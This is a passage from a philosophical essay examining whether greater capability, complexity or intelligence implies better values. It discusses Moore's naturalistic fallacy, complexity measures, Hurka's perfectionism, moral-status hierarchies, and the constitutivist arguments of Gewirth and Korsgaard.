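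"More of an agent" is less clear because accounts of agency differ. On most accounts that allow degrees, a man who chose his own cause, planned for it over many years and never wavered is more of an agent than a conscript who does whatever he is told. If the first man's cause is driving a minority out of the country, it makes sense to ask whether his values are better than the conscript's. Constitutivists may reply that full agency, properly understood, would commit him to moral norms that he is violating. But they argue for this at length, and they expect to persuade people who already know what "agent" means.

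The answer to the open question may still be yes. Moore says that what is more evolved may in fact also be better. He insists only that calling something more evolved is not the same as calling it better.

### Evolution and value without the fallacy

Moore lists ways of connecting evolution with ethics that involve no fallacy. One is to hold that evolution has in fact been progress. He thinks this is respectable but of little use, because a process can be progress on the whole without every change in it being an improvement. A person who wants guidance must still make an ethical judgement about whether each difference between more and less evolved creatures is a gain. The general verdict of progress cannot replace those judgements because it depends on them.

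The same is true of capability. Suppose adults generally have better values than small children, and are also more patient, better at arithmetic and better at hiding what they want. It does not follow that a being even better at hiding what it wants would have even better values. We would have to know which differences between adults and children made the adults' values better.

Another permissible view is that being more evolved is a criterion, or sign, of being better because the two go together, even though goodness does not consist in being more evolved. Moore says Spencer holds this view in his more careful moments. To establish it, one must first settle what is good, then compare two complicated sets of facts. Moore thinks that anyone who had managed to settle what was good, and how good each thing was, would hardly need evolution as a guide.

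Moore is too dismissive here. Before people had thermometers, they could tell hot from cold by touch, which let them discover that mercury rises as it gets hotter. They could then use mercury to measure things too hot to touch. Similarly, someone might judge the values of people they know, find that intelligence is a reliable indicator of those values, and use it to predict a stranger's. Moore is right that the initial judgements must not rely on intelligence. But the connection may hold only within the range where someone has checked it, and the beings whose values are hardest to judge directly may be far outside that range.

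Moore argues that the rise from simpler creatures to human beings happened because certain conditions held at a certain time, not because a law of nature required it. Under other conditions, he says, the same laws would have produced decline. He allows that evolutionary theory can help ethics by showing which goals are attainable and by what means, which is useful to someone who has already chosen a goal.

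### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Philosophers still disagree about how Moore's open question argument works. Shackel (2021) reads the original version as an argument by exhaustion, in which Moore considers whether "good" is complex, meaningless or simple and rules out the first two. A common objection is that Moore cannot rule out every definition by testing them one at a time, because an untested one might be correct. His defenders answer that repeated failures suggest a general gap between moral and non-moral ideas. The objection matters less here, because someone who infers better values from greater capability has already named the property in question, and Moore needs to refute only that definition.

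William Frankena raised a more serious objection in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he charged Moore with begging the question. Moore's argument requires that "pleasure is good" is not a tautology, but a person who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks it is one. Pointing out that the question "Is pleasure good?" seems open does not refute this person, who thinks it only seems open.

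Moore replies that the sentence does not look like a tautology, or even like "A bachelor is an unmarried man". This is fair, but it changes the argument from a proof into an appeal to evidence. If competent speakers find a question worth asking, that is some reason to think the meanings of the words do not answer it. Someone who defines "better" as "more evolved" then has to explain why so many people who use both terms every day fail to notice that they mean the same thing.

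One possible explanation comes from the paradox of analysis. If a correct analysis of a concept has exactly the same content as the concept, then "A brother is a male sibling" should be no more informative than "A brother is a brother". Yet people do learn something from some correct analyses. A child can pick out circles for years before learning that every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre. So people can use a concept competently without being fully aware of what it contains, and perhaps they use "good" in this way.

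A child who learns the definition of a circle sees that it describes the shapes she already called circles, and she can no longer seriously wonder whether some circle has points at different distances from its centre. W. D. Ross and later philosophers have argued that this does not happen with "good". Even someone who becomes convinced that pleasure is the only good still sees this as a view that others can dispute. Definitions in terms of capability do worse, because thinking about a man who plans nine humiliations makes it less plausible that "more complex" means "better".

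More sophisticated definitions may escape this difficulty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith defend the view that some moral statements are equivalent to non-moral ones, and that we can know this without observation. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* argues that their view also rests on a mistake. It reports a consensus that Moore did not refute every kind of naturalism, but notes that philosophers often accept his open question argument against the kind that relies on meaning. The claim that "better" means "more intelligent" is a particularly crude example of that kind.

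### Identities that people discover

Moore's argument is weakest where it moves from concepts to properties. PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* distinguishes three claims that philosophers have attacked under that name: that non-moral concepts can define moral ones, that moral properties are identical with non-moral properties, and that moral conclusions follow from non-moral premises. Moore did not clearly distinguish concepts from properties, so he thought that refuting the first claim also refuted the second.

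The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* uses David Brink's label, "the Semantic Test for Properties", for the assumption that two terms name the same property only if they mean the same. "Water" and "H2O" are a counterexample, because they differ in meaning but name the same thing. So a question about goodness can be open even if goodness is identical with some natural property.

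Brink, Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon are among the philosophers known as Cornell realists, after the university where several of them worked or studied. They hold that moral properties are natural properties that help explain what happens. For example, a revolution might break out because the government was unjust. On this view, people learn about goodness through observation and theory, as they learn about other things they cannot define in advance.

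A defender of the inference could use this idea to claim that goodness will turn out to be capability. Moore's argument does not rule that out, but the comparison with water sets a high standard of evidence. Chemists found that samples of water share a composition that explains why they boil, freeze and dissolve salt as they do. To make a parallel discovery, an investigator would have to find that the clearest examples of good values were all held by highly capable agents. But people of modest intelligence are often kind, and gifted people are sometimes cruel. An identity allows no exceptions, so a few such cases refute it, even if more capable people have better values on average.

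Other philosophers doubt that goodness resembles water. Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water has a gap, because it leaves open which property explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. Chemists filled the gap with H2O. He thought the concept of goodness has no such gap, because being good does not mean having whatever other property plays a certain role. A Cornell realist would deny this, so Parfit's reply depends on a disputed account of what "good" means.

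Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tried to settle the dispute with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts an earlier story about a planet whose inhabitants use the word "water" for the clear liquid in their lakes, which is a substance other than H2O. If one of them says "Water is not H2O", she does not contradict a chemist on Earth who says it is, because her word refers to a different substance.

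Suppose that "good" also refers to whichever property explains how people use the word, and that this property is promoting happiness on Earth but increasing complexity on the other planet. Their philosophers would call a vast, intricate and miserable civilisation good, and ours would call it bad. If "good" worked like "water", the two groups would be talking about different properties and would not contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons think that they plainly do disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a reason to doubt that a discovery could identify goodness with a natural property.

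The intuition is strong but not decisive. A Cornell realist can answer that the two groups disagree about what to build or support, even if their sentences do not contradict each other. Two people who say "Let's go left" and "Let's go right" are in conflict, though neither has said anything false. The example still poses a problem for anyone who infers better values from greater capability. Even if the other planet's inhabitants were far cleverer than us, their use of "good" for complexity would not show that we had been asking about complexity, and we would still have to decide whether to want what they want.

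The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether Moore's argument succeeds despite these objections, although even some critics think he noticed something important.

### Praise in descriptive premises

Non-cognitivists such as R. M. Hare think Moore had noticed the link between moral judgement and motivation that internalists defend. A purely descriptive phrase has no such link, so it can never capture the whole meaning of "good". Moore did not explain his argument this way, and a person can accept the explanation without being a non-cognitivist. It helps show why arguments from capability sometimes persuade people without an explicit bridge premise, since many of the words in them already express approval.

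Moore pointed out that Spencer used "more evolved" as if it meant "higher", and Spencer's text confirms this. Spencer calls infusoria the "very lowest creatures", molluscs a "superior" division and mankind "the highest of mammals". He then describes human groups the same way, contrasting the mansions of "higher races" with the grass shelters of "lower" ones. His evidence concerns food, clothing and buildings. A reader who agrees that a mansion takes more planning than a shelter made of branches, and who doesn't question the word "higher", has accepted a ranking of peoples that this evidence does not support. Moore comments that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us" when he mentions the belief that higher races had tended to outlive lower ones, such as the native peoples of North America.

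"Advanced" works similarly. In its descriptive sense it means further along in some process, and an advanced cancer is further along than an early one. In the phrase "an advanced civilisation" it usually expresses admiration too. The double use makes the following argument seem better than it is:

- B is more advanced than A.
- Whatever is more advanced is better.
- So B is better than A.

If "more advanced" means having faster computers or solving harder problems, an observer can check that B is more advanced, but it is far from obvious that the more advanced is always better. That claim is obvious if "advanced" is a term of praise, but then the observer still has to show that B deserves the praise. The argument is convincing only to a reader who doesn't notice the switch between the two meanings.

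The use of "intelligent" to mean "better" is harder to notice because the praise is often deserved. An intelligent decision is normally a good one, at least for the person who made it, and parents are pleased to hear that their child is intelligent. So when someone says that no intelligent being would devote itself to counting blades of grass, they may only be expressing a low opinion of counting grass, even though the remark sounds like a fact about minds. If so, the remark gives no reason to expect that a being exceptionally good at planning and prediction would lose interest in grass.

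Morari's claim that ethical cognition is part of intelligence has the same difficulty. If the claim is a discovery about how minds work, it needs evidence. If it is a definition, then a machine that could plan better than everyone on Earth but used that ability to make paperclips would not count as intelligent, though its abilities and goals would be the same.

A reader can test such arguments by replacing the flattering word with a report of what someone observed. "B is a higher intelligence, so we should respect its goals" becomes "B finds proofs that we cannot find, so we should respect its goals". The second version may still be defensible, but it now looks incomplete. The test is not fully reliable, because philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word such as "cruel" or "brave" can be fully separated from the evaluation. Someone who thinks "intelligent" is inseparable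 from praise can still use the word, but must admit that calling B intelligent is already partly an evaluation of B.

### The limits of a definition

Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concluded that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists' position without disproving naturalism. These naturalists want "better" to mean "more evolved" by definition, so that nobody can deny it, and also want "evolution makes things better" to be an important discovery. They cannot have both, because under that definition the second claim means only that evolution makes things more evolved.

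Someone could consistently define "better values" as "the values of a more capable being", and the inference from capability to better values would then be valid without further argument. But people who ask whether B's values are better than A's usually want to know whether to trust B with power or adopt its goals. The definition wouldn't answer that question, and they would need a word other than "better" to ask it.

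An argument from meaning can therefore show that a definition does not answer the question people were asking. It cannot show that capable beings have bad values, that capability and good values never go together, or that complexity or intelligence has no value of its own. Moore believed that the greatest goods were personal love and the appreciation of beauty, but he did not think this followed from the meaning of "good". Someone can likewise claim that complexity is good, and the open question argument will not refute the claim, though the claimant still has to support it.

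## Theories that measure worth by complexity or developed capacities

Several well-known theories connect worth with complexity or developed capacities. The connection is meant as a claim about what has value, and Moore's open question argument does not rule out such claims. Few of these theories go as far as the philosopher Nick Land's, in which intelligence is the source of all value.

Most of these theories belong to the perfectionist tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) associates perfectionism with theories that explain the human good through the development of human nature, and gives Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green as examples. On such theories, a being that develops its capacities further gains something of worth. Anyone who infers better values from this must also show that the being gains better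 values, and not just a better life, higher pleasures or greater achievements.

### Exercising one's capacities

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the human good is rational activity done well, or in accordance with virtue. A flute-player's function is to play the flute, and a good flute-player plays it well. If human beings as such also have a function, the good for a human being will lie in performing it well. Aristotle looks for that function among the things humans do and other living things do not. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, which leaves the use of reason.

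The argument gives a standard for judging humans as humans. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, notes that perfectionists often generalise it, so that the good of any natural thing is to develop its nature. An oak then does well by growing as oaks do, and a parasitic wasp does well by laying its eggs in a living caterpillar. But if each kind of being has its own standard, ranking one kind above another requires a further claim that some natures are higher. Bernard Williams objected that reason is not the only thing that sets humans apart, since they also make fires, despoil their environment and kill things for fun.

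The most serious gap is between reasoning well and reasoning towards good ends. Hurka asks whether a person who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people exercises rationality any less than if he had benefited them. This question would not have troubled Aristotle, because he distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever end one has set, and he thought it praiseworthy if the end is noble and mere villainy if the end is base. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character, which people acquire through upbringing and habit. Aristotle thought the best human life was a rational one, but he did not think that skill at achieving ends gives a person good ends.

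John Stuart Mill held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself but that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) describes his test for ranking them. One pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all people who are "competently acquainted" with both decidedly prefer it. Mill believed that such people prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it makes them less content, so he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

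One objection is that many people who can enjoy poetry choose to watch television. Mill replied that people lose their capacity for higher pleasures when they lack the time or opportunity to use it, and he doubted that anyone still equally open to both kinds had ever calmly preferred the lower. This makes his view very hard to disprove, because he can treat a preference for the lower pleasure as evidence that the judge is incompetent. It is also unclear who could compare Socrates' life with a pig's, since no one has lived both. A being far more intelligent than us might be the only competent judge of its own pleasures and ours, and we would then have to accept its judgment.

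Even if the test works, it ranks pleasures rather than aims. A con man may take intellectual pleasure in a well-constructed fraud. If he also knows the pleasure of drinking beer and prefers fraud, his preference is some evidence that fraud gives him a higher kind of pleasure, but not that he should defraud people. Mill would condemn the fraud because he judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness.

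In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes what he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the ability is more developed or more complex. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well will usually prefer chess. The reference entry *Aristotelian principle* treats the principle as a claim about human motivation, so on its own it does not imply that playing chess is better.

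Rawls links enjoyment to goodness by defining a person's good as what she would gain from the plan of life she would choose after careful and well-informed deliberation. Since people enjoy complex activities, they will usually choose plans that include some, but complexity itself does not make a plan good. Rawls imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. If that is the man's nature, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. Rawls also separates what is good for a person from what is right, so a burglar who loves intricate locks may have chosen a satisfying plan and still have no right to carry it out.

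### Measuring complexity

None of these three philosophers offers a way to measure complexity. The best-known mathematical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros scores very low because a program of a few words can print it. A novella of about a million bits scores well below a million because patterns in its spelling and grammar, along with repetition, allow a shorter program to print it.

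A record of a million coin flips, by contrast, almost certainly scores about a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than a record. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that much shorter than itself. By this measure, pure noise is more complex than any novella, proof or piece of music of the same length.

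Values can also be complex without being good. Suppose we present an agent with a million pairs of possible outcomes and record which one it prefers in each pair. If it chooses by flipping a coin, its list of preferences will be about as complex as a list can be. A person who always prefers the outcome with less suffering will have a much simpler list, because a short program could reproduce it from descriptions of the outcomes. If more complex values were better, the coin-flipper's values would be better than that person's.

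A defender will say that organised complexity is what matters. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a measure of this called effective complexity, which is the length of a concise description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Coin flips score close to zero on this measure. But someone has to decide which features are regularities and which are noise, and Gell-Mann accepted that this depends partly on what the observer considers important. A botanist and a timber merchant, for example, would describe the regularities of the same forest differently.

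Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, relies less on the observer. Roughly, a string is deep if the shortest programs that print it take a long time to run. A million zeros are shallow. So are a million coin flips, because the shortest program for them more or less contains the whole list and only has to print it. An almanac of planetary positions is deep because a short program can produce it from the laws of motion and a few starting positions, but only after a lot of calculation.

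Noise has little logical depth, but the output of pointless work can have a lot. Suppose a program takes a number, scrambles it by a fixed rule a trillion times and prints the result. If there is no shortcut, the result is very deep, but nobody has any use for it. To explain why the almanac is worth more, we would have to judge that the positions of the planets matter and the scrambled number doesn't, and logical depth does not supply that value judgement.

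A more general difficulty is that all three measures give opposite preferences almost the same score. If we list the preferences of someone who always wants less suffering and reverse each one, we get the preferences of an agent who always wants more. A program that prints either list can print the other if we add one short instruction to reverse the preferences, so the two lists have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. Reversing them takes very little time, so the lists also have almost the same depth. The same small change turns a description of one list's regularities into a description of the other's.

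The defender might reply that kindness takes a complex mind because kind people have to understand other people's feelings. That is sometimes true, but a cruel person who wants to hurt others as badly as possible has to understand their feelings just as well.

### Organic unity

Philosophers had an idea of organised complexity long before mathematicians did. According to Hurka, Idealists such as Hegel and F. H. Bradley held that value arises when diverse elements form a unified whole, and that greater diversity and tighter unity both increase it. Robert Nozick revived this idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposing that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity. A great painting unifies many colours and shapes, and a scientific theory unifies many observations. On this view, neither noise, which lacks unity, nor a blank wall, which lacks diversity, is worth much.

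Nozick also thought his account ranks living things in roughly the order most people would expect, with animals above plants and human beings above other animals. This is some evidence for his theory, but it would be stronger if he had an independent way to measure unity. Without one, we may be calling an organism highly unified partly because we already think highly of it.

The theory also has trouble accounting for evil. A secret police force that brings thousands of informers, files and prisons under one purpose is an impressive organic unity. The theory can explain why it is bad for the police to kill people or drive them mad, because this destroys other organic unities, namely the victims' lives. But it doesn't explain why ordinary pain is bad, because, as Hurka points out, a person in pain may still be as unified as before. Bradley argued that a unified self is necessarily virtuous,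 but Hurka asks why a self could not be just as unified around evil ends.

### Hurka's ranking of aims

Hurka is himself a perfectionist, and his book *Perfectionism* (1993) has a more exact theory of which beliefs and aims are worth having. He measures their worth by extent and hierarchy, which Hurka (2024) explains again in a series of lectures. A belief has greater extent if it concerns more objects, times and places, so a law of physics has greater extent than a fact about one lawn. An aim has greater extent if it covers a longer time or more people. Under hierarchy, a belief gains value from the other beliefs that a person uses it to explain, and an aim gains value from the other aims that a person achieves as means to it.

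To illustrate hierarchy, he gives each achieved aim one unit of value, plus one more for every other aim that served as a means to it. He attaches no significance to the exact numbers. Suppose Ruth assembles a cast and prepares the hall in order to put on a village play. To assemble the cast she holds auditions and runs rehearsals, and to prepare the hall she gets a permit and builds a set.

- Each of the four basic tasks scores 1, for a total of 4.
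- The cast and the hall each score 1, plus 2 for the tasks that served them, for a total of 6.
- The play scores 1, plus 6 for everything that served it, for a total of 7.

Ruth's project is therefore worth 17 units. Seven unrelated achievements of the same size would have been worth 7. If the other six aims had all been direct means to the play, with no middle level, the total would have been 13.

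Tom is a member of parliament who casts the deciding vote for a law on clean water. His vote scores 1 and the law scores 2, for a total of 3, so Ruth's aims are far better than his by hierarchy. But Tom's are better by extent, because his aim affects millions of people for decades and hers affects an audience for one evening. He comes out ahead overall only if his advantage in extent is worth more than 14 units. Hurka thinks that extent adds less and less value as it grows, up to a limit, but he isn't certain how much weight it should have, so the theory does not yet rank Ruth and Tom.

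The score also depends on how we count aims. Ruth could raise hers by counting every plank of the set as a separate aim. Hurka prevents this by counting mainly different kinds of aim, so an assembly-line worker's thousand identical movements also add little. In the parallel case of knowledge, he accepts that the division into kinds reflects a judgement about which differences are worth having, rather than a division found in nature. So even counting aims involves a value judgement.

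Hurka's theory connects capability with value, since a more capable being can carry out larger plans and consider more people and times. But greater capability can also lower a being's score. If Ruth were clever enough to find a company that would put on the whole play after one telephone call, her total would fall from 17 to 3. Hurka agrees that elegance is valuable too, and suggests crediting a single act that achieves several aims at once, though he is unsure how to combine this with the value of complexity.

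### A complicated cruelty and a simple kindness

The man who plans to humiliate nine former colleagues discovers a weakness in each of them and arranges an occasion to expose it. Those 18 steps score 1 each, the nine humiliations score 3 each, and his overall revenge scores 28, for a total of 73. A woman on a bus sees that a stranger has left his medicine on the seat and runs after him to return it. Catching him scores 1 and returning the medicine scores 2, so her total is 3.

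His plan also has more organic unity than her errand, takes longer to describe and exercises more of his abilities. Her errand does not score better on extent either, because extent counts the people an aim affects, whether it helps or harms them. The man would get the same 73 units if he arranged nine surprise parties, each suited to one colleague's tastes. Summarizing Hurka's lectures, Joseph Moore (2024) explains that the measures are purely formal, so reaching an evil goal may be no less an achievement than reaching a good one.

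One of Hurka's two replies to cases of this kind is that the revenge has some value as an achievement but is also vicious, and the evil of the vice should outweigh the good of the achievement. He admits that this is hard to guarantee, and his theory of virtue suggests one reason why. In *Value Theory* he argues that a good attitude always has less value than the thing it is directed at, so compassion for a pain cannot be as good as the pain is bad. If vice has a similar limit, a spiteful wish to cause a trivial embarrassment can only be slightly evil. But the plan for causing it could be enormously complex, and its value as an achievement might then outweigh the evil of the wish.

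The other reply is that an evil goal cancels any value the achievement would have had. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas note that anyone who doubts that difficulty could make genocide better in any way can retreat to a similar view, that only activities with good or neutral aims gain value from being difficult. This reply handles the revenge case more convincingly, but Hurka recognises that it partly gives up the idea that an achievement's value depends only on its form. We now have to know whether a plan's aim is evil before we count its steps.

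Gwen Bradford's *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion* (2013) raises a related puzzle. Hurka holds that it is good to pursue what is good and bad to pursue what is bad. Bradford thinks achievements get at least part of their value from the pursuit itself, even when the goal is evil. The revenge would then be bad because it pursues something bad, but partly good because it is a demanding pursuit.

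Neither reply supports the inference from complexity to better values. Hurka calls the revenge vicious because of what the man wants, not because his plan is too simple. For Hurka, virtue is caring in the right way about good and bad things, such as by wanting other people to be happy. The woman on the bus does this, unlike the man. A person of very limited intelligence can also want someone else's pain to stop for that person's sake.

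### The moral status of more capable beings

In the encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) observes that some versions of the theory have been hostile to equality while others have favoured it. If some activities are better than others, it may seem natural to rank the beings who can perform them. Hurka attributes to Nietzsche the view that a society's value depends mainly on its few most excellent members, so everyone else should devote themselves to improving those few lives. Perfectionists need not accept this view. According to Moore, Hurka's own version adds up achievements across everyone, so many modest ones can be worth more than a few great ones.

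Theories of moral status concern how much a being's interests count, not how valuable its achievements are. Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchy of status in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He argues that animals matter morally but less than people, because they have less developed psychological capacities, such as those for complex thought and for planning their own lives. If a mouse had, say, a tenth of a person's status, ten units of its pain would count as much as one unit of a person's. Kagan suggests that in practice we should use a few broad levels of status, so that ordinary differences in intelligence between people don't affect their status.

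This reasoning does not require humans to rank highest. Jeff McMahan has argued that if psychological capacities explain why people have higher status than animals, we must take seriously the possibility that beings with much greater capacities would have higher status than us. It might then be worse to kill one of them than to kill one of us. Some people will see this as a reason to reject the hierarchy. Others will reply that humans, who are used to ranking first, would naturally dislike a principle that put someone else above them.

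Allen Buchanan is more sceptical that any being could have a higher moral status than persons. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he suggests that the status of a person depends on a threshold. Any being that can respond to reasons and be accountable to others has this status, and being better at these things does not raise it. On this view, cognitive enhancement could produce people much more capable than anyone alive today without giving them a higher moral status. Buchanan allows that enhancement might still threaten other people's rights, for example if enhanced people set up forms of cooperation in which nobody else could take part.

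Rawls illustrates threshold views with a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Similarly, people who have the required minimum capacity for a sense of justice can be equals, even if some have more of it. The comparison shows that equal status is compatible with unequal capacities, but not why the threshold should matter more than the differences above it. Newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities may also fall below the threshold, which is a problem for these views.

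Peter Singer avoids both problems by giving equal weight to equal interests. If two beings suffer equally intense pain, their pain counts equally, whatever else they can do. Singer accepts that beings with plans for the future may lose more when they die. But this difference comes from how much they have at stake, so recognising it doesn't require giving their interests extra weight because of their status.

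We can assess whether greater capability implies better values without settling this dispute. Suppose Kagan's principle does extend upwards, and a being with ten times our status would get one unit of amusement from causing a person 100 units of pain. Its amusement counts as 10 and the pain as 100, so the being should not hurt the person. If it would get 20 units of amusement instead, a theory that only added up weighted interests would allow the cruelty, because 200 is more than 100. But the theory would allow it because the being had so much to gain, which gives us no reason to admire or share the wish to hurt people for fun.

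A being's moral status also stays the same when its aims change. A nurse who leaves her job to defraud pensioners has much worse aims than before but the same moral status. If two beings had ten times our status, one might want to protect humanity and the other to enslave it, and at least one of them would be wrong.

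## Whether being an agent commits one to morality

Some philosophers think that simply being an agent, which involves choosing means, weighing alternatives and acting, commits one to moral principles. On their view, even a being that wanted to enslave humanity would be committed to these principles and would be violating them. They argue that nobody can opt out of morality the way people can opt out of duelling, because opting out is itself something an agent does.

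The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that an unconditional moral law must be connected with the idea of a rational being that has a will. Such a being acts on principles that it can state to itself, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it." It can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so Kant thought that desires alone could not supply its principles. That left only the general form of a law to guide it, and his categorical imperative therefore tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and his own would not get him the money.

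Critics have long objected that the form of a law is not enough to derive a morality from. Kant's lying borrower could adopt a principle so specific that only he will ever meet its conditions, and his scheme would still work if everyone followed that principle. Many readers also think Kant had given up trying to derive the moral law from rational agency by 1788, when he called our awareness of that law a "fact of reason". Constitutivists have tried to complete the derivation.

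### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) contains one of the most explicit attempts. Unlike Searle's derivation, it needs no institution, only an agent with a purpose, who goes through it in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, whatever they are, so I must have them.
3. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
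4. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes to fulfil.
5. So every agent has this right.

"Good" has a very weak sense here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, a burglar regards burglary as good if he thinks it worth doing by any standard at all. Freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health, food and shelter. It also includes not losing what one already has, for example through theft or broken promises, and having the means to do more, such as education and self-esteem.

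Gewirth concludes that agents must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own, a requirement he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. The principle also requires agents to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, unless helping would mean a comparable loss to the agents. If the argument works, the burglar contradicts himself by breaking into a house, because he denies the householder a right that he must claim for himself on the same grounds.

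Gewirth thinks this avoids Hume's Law because the argument starts from the agent's own judgement that his purpose is good, which is not purely descriptive. But this starting point limits Gewirth to trying to prove that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights, not that they have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that this makes no practical difference. It may matter, though, because having to accept a claim does not prove that it is true. For example, a woman choosing between two jobs must assume that she could take either, but this does not prove that she has free will. Still, if every agent had to accept that others have rights, agency would be strongly linked to moral belief.

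### From need to right

Most critics attack the step from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "I have a right to them", or the step from my right to everyone's. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends the first step by trying to show that no agent can consistently deny having the right. Suppose the burglar denies it. Rights of this kind impose duties on others, so he is denying that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone. If they may interfere, then it is permissible for him not to have them. But he has accepted that he *must* have them, and he cannot take that back while he still has purposes, so he has to withdraw his denial.

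The legal philosopher Martin Golding doubted that "I must have them" contradicts "others may interfere." He thought the first states what the agent needs, while the second is about what morality allows. A chess player can similarly think "I must take her queen" and "She may defend it" without contradicting himself.

Gewirth replies that both statements are prudential, meaning that they rest on the agent's own interests. The burglar says that his interests require him to have freedom and well-being, so he cannot add that his interests permit him to lack them. This restores the contradiction, but it weakens the right. If two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will hold only one of them, each needs it and must regard losing it as unacceptable from his own point of view, but neither has to think that the other has any reason to let go. Needing the plank therefore does not establish a right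 to it, if having that right means that the other man has a reason to let go. If the right means only that one's own interests require the other man to let go, both sailors have it, but neither can infer from it how to treat the other.

Gewirth points out that people can claim rights against others who do not recognise those rights, as slaves have done against their masters. But slaves who demanded freedom generally thought that slavery was wrong, not merely that it was bad for them, so their example does not show that self-interest is enough to ground a right.

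Golding also imagined an amoralist who never talks about rights, and so neither claims nor denies having any. Gewirth had already raised this objection against himself. He concedes that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without every kind of "ought", but he argues that no agent can. Suppose the amoralist is in a burning house and can escape only through a window. He will accept "I ought to climb out of the window", and therefore "I ought to be free to climb out". According to Gewirth, it follows that other people ought not to stop him.

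The amoralist probably has to accept that he ought to climb out. But what one person ought to do for his own purposes does not settle what others ought to do. A striker ought to shoot, for example, even though the goalkeeper ought to stop the shot. Deryck Beyleveld, one of Gewirth's main defenders, makes the same inference more briefly in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*. He goes from "I ought to pursue the conditions of my agency" to the claim that others ought not to interfere with those conditions against the agent's will, on the grounds that the agent needs them in order to pursue them. This explains why the agent wants others not to interfere, but not why he must think that they ought not to.

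### From one agent's right to everyone's

Even if the burglar has to claim a right to freedom and well-being, he might base the claim on a trait few others share, such as unusual cleverness. Gewirth answers that he would then have to accept "If I were not clever, I would not have this right." But a burglar who lost his cleverness in an accident would still have purposes, and would still have to claim the right in order to pursue them. He therefore has to base his claim on being an agent with purposes, and the householder is also such an agent.

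This is a good argument against basing the right on cleverness, but the burglar can base his right on his own interests instead. He can then agree that the householder's interests give the householder an equally good claim. Each of them must demand that the other leave him alone, just as each sailor must want the plank, but this gives the burglar no more reason than before to grant the householder's demand.

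The dispute therefore depends on what "right" implies. If a right gives others a reason to comply, then a right held by every agent gives the burglar a reason to stay out of the house, but it is hard to see how his needs alone could give him such a right. If a right means only that his interests require others to comply, his needs easily establish it, but extending the same right to everyone else does not constrain him.

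*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* defends *Reason and Morality* on this point. It argues that a prudent person must identify with the role of an agent in general, and not only with her particular purposes, and that she therefore has reason to recognise the rights of everyone in that role. A prudent person does have reason to protect her general ability to act, since she does not know what she will want in ten years. But the ability she has reason to protect is her own. A burglar who plans carefully for his old age can care nothing for agents in general without seeming imprudent.

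### Korsgaard and Velleman

Christine Korsgaard does not start from what an agent needs. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she starts from what makes a movement an action rather than something that merely happens in a person. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes her argument roughly as follows:

1. An action must come from the agent as a whole, and not just from some force at work inside her.
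2. Human beings can step back from their impulses, so instinct does not decide for them which ones to act on.
3. They therefore need principles that determine which impulses give them reasons.
4. By choosing and acting on such principles, a person makes herself into a unified agent.
5. The reasons that these principles provide must be public, meaning that every rational agent could accept them.
6. So every agent must act on principles that she could will as universal laws.

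Korsgaard derives much of morality from this, because a principle that everyone must be able to accept is Kant's categorical imperative. She also thinks that it binds everyone unconditionally, because people can't give up acting as they can give up chess. She calls acting our "plight", since even choosing not to act is something a person does.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that reasons must be public. A woman who wants both to drink and to finish her thesis needs some principle for deciding between them, or she will simply be moved by whichever impulse is strongest. It is less clear that the principle must be one that strangers could accept. G. A. Cohen raised this problem using the example of a Mafioso who lives by a strict code of strength and honour. The Mafioso steps back from his impulses, resists fear and pity when the code requires it, and knows exactly who he is. He seems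 to have unified himself around a principle that his victims would reject.

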